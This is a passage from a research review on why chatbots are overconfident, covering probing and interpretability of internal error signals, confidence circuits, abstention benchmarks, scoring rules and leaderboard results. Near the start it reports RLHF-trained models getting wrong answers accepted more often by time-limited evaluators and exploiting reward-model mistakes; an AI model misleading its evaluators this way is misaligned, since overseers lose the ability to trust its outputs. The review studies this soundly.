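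In one task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of answers and arguments in this kind of task, and one trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two chatbots. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

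RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it made the evaluators worse at judging them:

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

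With the task-specific reward model, evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. The share of wrong answers they caught fell from 59% to 35%. Under the hypothetical scoring scheme in the theory section, the model would guess only when more than about 41% sure before that drop, and almost always after it.

The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback itself. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programs. They had seen that people checked programs in a way similar to running the two simplest tests, so they rewarded any program that passed those tests. This training is closer to RLVR with a weak checker.

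The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, a lot to check in three minutes, and evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more errors. But giving people more time when they supply the training data may not be enough. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit and had been told to do their best. Training the chatbot on that reward model still raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 24.1 points, about as much as the 23.5 points with the general reward model. The task-specific model only approximated those people's judgements, and the chatbot could exploit its mistakes.

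## What models register internally and what they say

An overconfident chatbot may have no internal sign of which answers are doubtful, or it may have one and fail to express it. Developers have to restore this information if post-training erases it, but if it survives, they mainly need to connect it to the model's words. Researchers look for it in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token.

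They use two main methods. In probing, researchers train a small classifier on the activations to predict something about the answer, such as whether it is right. A linear probe estimates

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and the classifier learns $w$ and $b$. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and the further $h$ lies along it, the more likely the probe considers the answer to be right. In intervention, researchers change activations while the model runs and see how its output changes. For example, they can steer the model by adding a multiple of some direction $d$ to $h$, or ablate a component by replacing what it computes. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers need interventions to show that an activation affects the output.

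### Information about errors that the output leaves out

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to detect errors in the answers of four open models. The probes worked best on the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table compares their AUROC with the best score from token probabilities and from P(True), for two finished chatbots:

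| Chatbot and task | Token probabilities | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, pronoun reference | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, pronoun reference | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labelled answers to the same task, while the other two signals used no labels. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one task and tested it on another, it rarely beat token probabilities unless the two tasks needed similar skills. So the activations don't seem to contain a single, general signal of truth that a chatbot could report.

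A probe might also succeed just by recognizing hard questions. On trivia, a probe that read Mistral's activations at the end of the question, before any answer, reached 0.76. In another test, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe pick one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model was usually wrong but occasionally right, or gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often. Difficulty can't explain this gain because all 30 answers responded to the same question, so the probe must have used information about the answers themselves.

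The probes were worse at detecting errors that a model repeats. Their AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for identifying questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. If so, a probe will miss a popular misconception that the model recalls as readily as a fact.

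### Recognizing a name without knowing the answer

Whether a model recognizes the person or thing in a question is one source of internal information about its limits. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), using sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models. These are separate networks that break activations down into a small number of active "features", which are often easier to interpret than single neurons. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong.

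Some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones. One feature responded to unknown names in all four categories, including an invented player called Wilson Brown and a film called "20 Angry Men". Steering with it also reduced later parts of the network's attention to the name, which suggests that the feature regulates whether the model tries to retrieve facts.

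The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the features they found also affected the chat model. When Ferrando and colleagues amplified the unknown-name feature in the smaller chat model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed that direction from the model's weights, it declined far fewer. They conclude that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. This is close to what Schulman's argument requires, but it doesn't show that human feedback made the connection. Gemma's developers included training data that encouraged the model to decline, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of imitation from those of preference learning.

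The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also very strong, about twice the size of the activations they changed, so they show what the feature can do more than what it normally does. When the researchers asked the smaller model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only slightly. The model's recognition of names therefore affected whether it answered more than it affected what the model reported about its own knowledge. In another Gemma chat model, a feature associated with uncertainty separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 on questions the model answered rather than declined, so some information about likely errors was present even when the model answered.

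Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They approximated the model with a more interpretable copy, traced how its features influenced one another, and tested the resulting explanation by intervening in the original model. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, Haiku responded that it was sorry but couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name.

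In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for familiar people and topics inhibit this group, which lets the model answer when a user asks, for example, which sport Michael Jordan plays. When the researchers amplified the familiarity features on the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features on the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" instead of naming basketball.

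The circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. The familiarity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. It declined without any intervention when asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. This suggests one way a chatbot can become overconfident about subjects it has partly learned, since recognizing a name doesn't guarantee that it can recall a particular fact about the person.

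Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to decline during fine-tuning, which trained it not to guess when it acts as the assistant. Assistant training can therefore make a model more cautious about unfamiliar names, even though it often inflates the probabilities of the answers the model does give. But the researchers compared two prompt formats in one finished model, so their results don't isolate the effect of human feedback or any other training stage. Their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Activating the "unknown name" features also didn't make the model decline the Michael Jordan question, so the circuit they describe is probably only part of the mechanism.

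### The components that write high confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence scores. They studied two 3-billion-parameter chatbots, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each chatbot answered a factual question, then gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 99. The researchers took the model's logits from just before it produced this number and subtracted the average for several low scores from the average for several high ones. The difference, $L$, measures how strongly the model favours a high score.

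They then took questions the model had answered wrongly and made a second version of each conversation, with the true answer in place of the model's own. In many cases, this sharply *lowered* $L$, meaning that the model had more confidence in its own wrong answer than in the truth. The researchers selected these cases and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the drop. For a connection from component $a$ to component $b$, the score is

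$$\text{score}(a \to b) = \bigl(\text{out}_a^{\text{own}} - \text{out}_a^{\text{true}}\bigr) \cdot \overline{\frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{in}_b}}$$

The first factor is the change in $a$'s output between the two versions. The second is how sensitive $L$ is to $b$'s input, averaged over points between the two versions. A connection scores highly if its signal changes a lot and the confidence score depends on that signal.

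Keeping only about 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections reproduced at least 70% of the effect, and cutting the top 3,000 removed 74 to 79% of the original preference for high scores. When the researchers disabled components one at a time, the ones that mattered most were mainly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across question sets.

The researchers next steered the ten highest-ranked components away from high confidence, on all the questions. For each model and test, the table shows results at the steering strength that gave the lowest ECE. PopQA and NQOpen consist of short open-ended questions.

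| Chatbot and test | ECE, before → after | Brier score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.49 → 0.11 | 0.43 → 0.13 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.57 → 0.02 | 0.50 → 0.16 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.55 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.16 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.51 → 0.09 | 0.45 → 0.20 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.31 → 0.26 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.17 → 0.07 | 0.27 → 0.24 |

Steering improved calibration in every case, but lowering every score can also do this in an overconfident model, and Zhao and colleagues didn't report AUROC. On MMLU, the Brier scores after steering were still close to the 0.25 that a model would get by always stating 50%. For Llama on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, which suggests that the stronger intervention removed some useful information. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts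 stated scores into probabilities, gave a lower ECE than steering in all four comparisons. The researchers present steering as evidence about how the model works and don't claim that it is the best way to fix calibration.

A further test showed that the circuit isn't detecting truth. The researchers replaced Qwen's wrong answers on PopQA with several alternatives. When Qwen had called Henry Feilden an architect, for example, they substituted "politician" (the right answer), "political leader", "priest" or "board game". On average, substituting the right answer lowered $L$ by 8.5, a plausible wrong one by 7.7 and an unrelated phrase by 8.7. The circuit appears to raise confidence in whatever answer the model chose, which fits chatbots' higher confidence in answers presented as their own.

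But the researchers found the circuit using cases they had selected because substituting the true answer lowered confidence. On other questions, substituting the true answer raised confidence, and they traced this increase to a second circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the first. The models may therefore contain some truth-sensitive confidence signals outside the circuit that inflates their scores.

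Zhao and colleagues suggest that post-training may strengthen this mechanism, citing the earlier finding that reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. But they studied only finished chatbots, and they propose comparing base, SFT and RLHF versions next.

### Stated confidence as readiness to commit

A model's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to stand by an answer more than whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, the models saw their answers again and decided whether to give them to a user or reply "I don't know". They hadn't been told about this decision when they gave their ratings.

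In four models tested without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68, while token probabilities reached 0.62 to 0.80. AUROC measures discrimination, not calibration, so this doesn't contradict the earlier finding that GPT-4's stated probabilities were better calibrated than its token probabilities. Stated confidence usually predicted the models' later decisions much better than it predicted whether they were right.

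A less interesting explanation is that a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence is below some threshold. Its confidence would then predict that decision well even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that could be predicted from token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. In the Gemma models, activations just after the answer already contained information about the later decision. The activation directions for the decision and for correctness were nearly perpendicular, so a change along one would hardly affect the other.

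Experiments with Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) suggest that the model stores confidence information immediately after its answer and retrieves it when stating a confidence score. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the evidence to three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. A direction built from the probability of backtracking after a proposed answer steered stated confidence poorly, so the models' internal representation of confidence seems to encode more than that probability.

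### Internals before and after preference training

Comparisons with base models suggest that post-training leaves much of the underlying information in place. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base, SFT and finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They found a truth direction in each version by subtracting the average activations for false statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", from those for true ones. The directions were very similar before and after post-training, and the base model's direction could be used to intervene in the later versions. However, the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed considerably.

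Distinguishing simple true statements from false ones is easier than recognizing an error in one's own answer. Orgad and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they probed base models as well as chatbots. One probe identified trivia questions to which a model gave more than ten different answers in 30 attempts. Its AUROC was 0.90 for the Mistral base model and 0.84 for the chatbot, and 0.89 for both versions of Llama 3. Each model makes its own errors, so the comparison is rough, but information about doubt clearly remained after post-training. When sampled answers stop revealing which ones are doubtful, as Huang and colleagues found, that information may therefore still be present inside the model.

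Parts of the mechanism for stating confidence also exist before assistant training. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), a single direction in the Qwen2.5 7B base model correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly, although the prompt never mentioned confidence. Directions that changed stated confidence in base models also worked in their instruction-tuned versions. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that neurons that predict hallucinations emerge during pre-training. Amplifying these neurons made models more likely to accept false premises and agree with users.

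These findings don't explain how post-training inflates confidence. Du and colleagues tested entropy neurons as a possible cause, since they can make a model less certain by scaling down its logits. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, so these neurons can't account for the difference in confidence. Most of these studies used small open models and short questions with known answers, so their results may not carry over to larger chatbots or long replies.

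*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looks most closely at preference training itself, but it tests a different kind of self-knowledge. Researchers added a direction representing a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They compared how often it answered "yes" with and without an injection. The SFT version of Olmo 3.1 32B couldn't tell the two situations apart, while the version after DPO could to a modest extent.

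They then trained copies of the SFT model in different ways on 5,000 preference pairs. One copy learns only to imitate the preferred answers, which provides the control that the before-and-after studies of calibration lacked.

| Training added to the SFT model | Correct detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | +14 points |
| DPO with preference labels shuffled | +1 point |
| DPO with preference labels reversed | −22 points |
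| Imitation of the preferred answers | −14 points |

The improvement thus depended on learning to favour the better answer over the worse one, not on any particular subject in the preference data. Further training on good answers didn't produce it.

Post-training also seems to suppress some of this ability. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the Gemma 3 27B chatbot, it detected 64% of injected concepts, up from 11%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, and so report less than they can detect. But detecting an artificial change to activations differs from noticing a likely error, and the experiment didn't test whether preference training makes models better at reporting doubt about their answers.

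## Testing whether models decline to answer

A model may hold information about its likely errors and still answer every question, so researchers also test whether models decline. The simplest measure is the abstention rate, which is how often a model says "I don't know". But a model that declines every question makes no false statements and is useless. Two models with the same abstention rate can also differ in how well they choose which questions to decline. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right and declines to answer 40 of the 100. If it picks the 40 at random, it gives about 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones. If it picks exactly the ones it would have missed, it gives 60 right answers and no wrong ones.

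### Fabrication and unanswerable questions

The oldest result, from 2022, favours human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a supplied text, where the answer should use only information from the input. Human feedback was likely to help here because raters can check a summary against the text. But InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so comparing it with GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of training on human preferences. Keeping to a supplied text is also a different skill from declining a question whose answer the model doesn't know.

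Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested declining itself. They collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that nobody could properly answer as asked, mixed with answerable ones. One of their examples is a user whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her, without mentioning her weight. They sorted the questions into six types (the illustrations here are invented):

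| Type | Why a definite answer is wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | What did Shakespeare eat on the day he finished *Hamlet*? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who holds the marathon record today? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Is it better to live in a city or a village? |
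| Underspecified context | The situation described lacks a needed detail | A baker sold some loaves before noon and 12 after. How many in all? |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user wants to know | How long is the flight? |

Kirichenko and colleagues counted any response that avoided a definite answer as an abstention, including one that pointed out a false premise or answered only part of the question. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the responses and matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained. The tested models seldom abstained on answerable questions, so high recall didn't usually come from abstaining on everything.

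Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 checkpoints against the Llama 3.1 base model to separate the effects of each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and then DPO tended to raise both recall and accuracy in most of the six scenarios. The exception was questions with underspecified context, where recall dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the training examples contained few such questions. The last stage, RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, reduced abstention. The researchers suspect that models rewarded for clear-cut answers also try to give them to questions without a clear answer.

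So in this recipe preference optimization helped models to abstain, although the preference judgements came largely from language models and not from human raters.

Training for reasoning had a clearer downside. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the chatbot each was made from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on mathematics and science, the subjects in which they had become more accurate. For some of these tests, the researchers took standard problems and deleted everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and answered anyway.

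Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed about the same on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and fell on another. Its written reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but the model then gave a definite answer anyway. Describing when to abstain in the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) raised recall with little loss of precision. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date.

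### A scoring rule stated in the prompt

The right response to the unanswerable questions is to abstain. For an ordinary factual question, it depends on the model's confidence and on how serious an error would be, which users rarely specify. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) specify this in the prompt by telling the model that a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention $t$. By Chow's rule, the model should then answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $t$. The equivalent error penalty in the 2025 paper gives the same threshold.

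They tried this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts. They also tried an outside check, in which the model answered twice and judged whether its answers agreed, and the system replaced the answer with an abstention if they didn't. The table gives the scores when a wrong answer loses one point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The shares of wrong and declined answers follow from the published scores by subtraction.

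| Model | Right / wrong / declined, no rule stated | Score, no rule | Score, rule stated | Score, no rule but with check | Score, rule and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

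Stating the rule helped all four models. The check alone helped about as much or more, even without any mention of the penalty. Disagreement among the models' own answers was therefore a usable sign of doubt, which the models didn't fully use when deciding whether to answer.

The four models scored worse at higher confidence thresholds. Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as $t$ rose, in all cases but one. Yet at 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, which is what a model would score by always abstaining. At the 75% threshold, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of the answers given were right. The increase in abstentions was therefore far too small. The researchers used default settings and warn that the test is not a controlled comparison between models. It also can't show which part of training caused the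 overconfidence, since all four are finished products whose training methods are undisclosed.

### The wording of the offer to abstain

Moon tested whether a model that abstains more under a stated scoring rule is applying the rule. The test covered the 12 checkpoints of the four open recipes (the SFT, preference and final stages of each) and used short questions from the TriviaQA and PopQA datasets. Half the prompts stated only the scoring rule. The other half added a one-line instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain".

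At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Changing the threshold did almost nothing:

| Model | Rule only, 50% → 90% threshold | Rule and line, 50% → 90% threshold | Line without any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 80% → 68% | 97% → 98% | 58% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8% → 3% | 82% → 78% | 23% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 5% → 5% | 95% → 94% | 81% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% → 8% | 92% → 94% | 48% |
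| Average of all 12 checkpoints | 24% → 19% | 93% → 92% | 54% |

Without the line, a stricter threshold slightly lowered abstention, which is inconsistent for any model whose beliefs stay the same. With the line, abstention was already so high that it could barely rise. But four other open models abstained on only 38 to 66% of questions with the line, and their abstention rates rose by at most 3.4 percentage points between the 50% and 90% thresholds.

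Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than changing the threshold did. At a 75% threshold, the abstention rate was 35% with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another. It was 55% when the prompt permitted abstention without giving a threshold. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at any higher threshold. When the prompt contained only the rule, an average of 13.5% of questions broke this pattern, and for one checkpoint 40% did.

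These models might have failed because they had no estimate of their chance of being right, or because they had one and didn't compare it with the threshold. Moon tried to separate these explanations by giving the models an estimate. The prompt showed the model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. On Moon's measure, a model that applied the rule would score 1 and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, so they partly applied the rule when given the probability, but their abstention on ordinary questions hardly changed with the threshold either.

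The evidence covers open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the four final checkpoints scored lower than they would have by always abstaining, at confidence thresholds of both 75% and 90%. The commercial models in Kalai and colleagues' test did too, but they abstained more at the higher threshold, which none of the four checkpoints detectably did. Larger or more heavily trained models probably adjust to the threshold, if only partly.

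In Moon's comparison of training stages, the preference stage raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions but improved the score under the stated rule in all four recipes. At 75%, all 12 checkpoints still had negative scores, which is worse than always abstaining. Together with the Tülu 3 results in AbstentionBench, the improvement is a reason not to infer a model's abstention behaviour from its token probabilities, since the same training stage can make the probabilities worse while improving the model's decisions.

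### A threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply a threshold, a program can. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question, then measured P(True) for each answer in a fresh conversation. A curve fitted to questions with known answers converted P(True) into the probability that the answer was right. The program passed the answer on only if this probability was above the threshold $t$.

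The table compares this with the prompt that mentions abstention, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. Scores are points per question above what a model would earn by always abstaining. The last column shows what a perfect selector would earn by submitting every correct answer and abstaining on the rest.

| Threshold | Share answered, prompt / program | Accuracy of those answers | Score, prompt / program | Perfect selection |
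|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | +0.025 / +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 75% | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | +0.008 / +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 90% | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.005 / +0.001 | +0.047 |

The program necessarily answers fewer questions as the threshold rises. At a 50% threshold, it clearly beat the prompt for all 12 checkpoints and scored about 39% of what perfect selection would. At 75%, it scored about 10%, and the difference from the prompt was too small to be sure of.

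The gain at 50% probably came from answering more questions rather than from choosing them better. When Moon made P(True) decline as many questions as the prompt had, P(True) was not clearly better at choosing which ones. Under the rule alone, the models declined about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than P(True) would have, but this ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more across checkpoints and depended on who graded the replies. Many replies under this prompt did not say they were abstaining, so a language model had to judge from their content whether they contained an answer. It is therefore unclear whether these small models decline the right questions, although Moon measured quite precisely how often they decline.

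Moon fitted the curve in this comparison on questions from the same pool as the test, and also tried fitting it on one dataset and using it on the other. With a curve fitted on TriviaQA and a threshold of 75%, the program answered 29% of PopQA questions and scored worse than always abstaining and 0.071 points below the prompt. The curve fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA, but the program still beat the prompt by 0.104 points at a threshold of 50% and did about as well as the prompt at 75%. A developer who calibrates on one type of question therefore can't assume that the threshold will work for another. Without any fitted curve, the raw P(True) values also did worse than always abstaining at 75%.

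### Training a model to follow a threshold

Moon next tried to train the rule into Olmo 3 7B, using 2,276 trivia questions with a stated threshold of either 50% or 90%. The model was trained to answer when the fitted probability was above the threshold and to abstain otherwise. It then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold and none at 90%, roughly as intended. At 30%, a threshold it had not seen in training, it should have answered more questions than at 50%, but it answered only 17%.

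Its caution was also fragile. At 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words.

A second version was trained on four thresholds. It answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and almost never reversed a decision as the threshold rose. It did better than always abstaining at 40% and 60%, two thresholds not used in training, but not at 75%, and the request for brevity still removed its caution. It also failed a test Moon had set in advance, which required its decisions at each new threshold to match the fitted probabilities at that threshold better than at a neighbouring one.

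A model can learn to decline questions that are hard for everyone without learning anything about its own gaps. To check whether the first version had done this, Moon trained a control on labels from a different model. The first version chose which questions to answer no better than the control did, so Moon describes what it learned as a sense of difficulty rather than self-knowledge. In a single run on another chatbot, Qwen2.5 7B, training on the model's own labels worked better than training on another model's, and the trained model did better than always abstaining at the unseen threshold of 75%. The failure on Olmo 3 therefore doesn't show that such training can't work.

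Moon also trained Olmo 3 to state the fitted probability as its confidence. In two of three runs, the trained model stated 29% for about 99% of its answers. It was less overconfident than before, and the Brier score improved, but users can't tell which answers to doubt when almost every answer has the same stated confidence.

### SimpleQA and forced guesses

How often commercial models abstain has changed a good deal. OpenAI's summary of a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues compares two small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini declined 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, although o4-mini makes almost three times as many errors.

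The 2026 article repeats the comparison and adds a second condition, in which the prompt tells the model that only right answers count and that it should always guess:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

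The two GPT-5-mini rows can be used to estimate how many correct answers the model lost by abstaining. When told to guess, it answered an additional 61.7% of questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about as accurate as before, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. A model that declined at random would be about equally accurate on both groups, so GPT-5-mini was largely declining questions it was less likely to get right.

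The same calculation applies to Claude Opus 4.5 in the four-model test. It declined about a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was instructed to guess. Its guesses on the declined questions were therefore right about a quarter of the time, compared with 55% for the questions it answered. It too tended to decline questions it was more likely to get wrong, though it gave up more right answers for each error it avoided.

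Even GPT-5-mini answered too often for a user who minds errors as much as they value right answers, since most of its answers were wrong. The improvement shows that post-training can produce selective abstention in a commercial model, but not that human ratings produced it, because OpenAI's models of different generations may differ in every part of their training.

### AA-Omniscience and the models of autumn 2026

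For newer models, the most recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of difficult factual questions in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, launched in October 2026. Artificial Analysis is a company that compares AI models. It publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a hallucination rate:

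$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it failed to get right. People could easily mistake it for the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. The published figures are enough to work out how two of these models divide their responses, and the same is possible for GPT-5.5, which Artificial Analysis tested on an earlier set of questions:

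| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |
| GPT-5.5 (earlier questions) | 20 | 57% | about 37% | about 6% | about 86% |

Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Carbon, but when it doesn't have the right answer it usually gives a wrong one, while Carbon usually doesn't. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 scores about 9 points higher. If each wrong answer loses one point, Carbon scores 8 points higher. If each loses three points, which makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. However, the models weren't told of such a penalty and might have answered differently if they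 had been.

Using the hallucination rate alone can reward a model for declining too much. A model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right has a rate of 100%. If it instead declines half of the questions at random, it gets 30 right and 20 wrong, and its rate falls to 20 out of 70, or 29%, even though it has learned nothing about its limits. The net score penalizes the random declining, falling from 20 to 10.

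On an earlier version of the test, for example, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it can reach 1% only by declining nearly all the others. On the October version, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Its net score isn't among the top three, so it must get fewer than half of the questions right. It may be declining exactly the questions it would miss, or also many that it could have answered correctly. Only a second run with forced guesses, as in the SimpleQA comparison, would show which.

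Net scores have risen quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The top score was 33 in spring 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44 in September (GPT-6 Astra). The October version drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with these earlier scores. Part of the rise comes from better knowledge, as the highest accuracy went from 57% in the spring to 67% in September. The gap between Carbon and Fable 5.1 suggests that developers also make quite different choices about when a model should decline, but none of these results isolates the effect of human raters on those choices.

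### What developers report

Developers have begun to publish some of these figures themselves. The system card for GPT-5 (the safety and testing report that accompanies a release) separates abstentions from errors on SimpleQA, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the nine release reports they checked. They offer their September 2026 review as an illustration, not a complete survey, and it doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or the Gemini 4 models. Most of the benchmarks in those reports already mark each answer right or wrong, so developers would only need to record a confidence score with each answer to measure calibration.

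A calibration score wouldn't replace a test of whether a model declines to answer. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong has a calibration error of zero if it always states 0% confidence. A model that always states 0% confidence but is always right has the worst possible calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want leaderboards to show calibration next to accuracy, and consider this compatible with Kalai and colleagues' error penalties.

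## Experiments that train models to be calibrated

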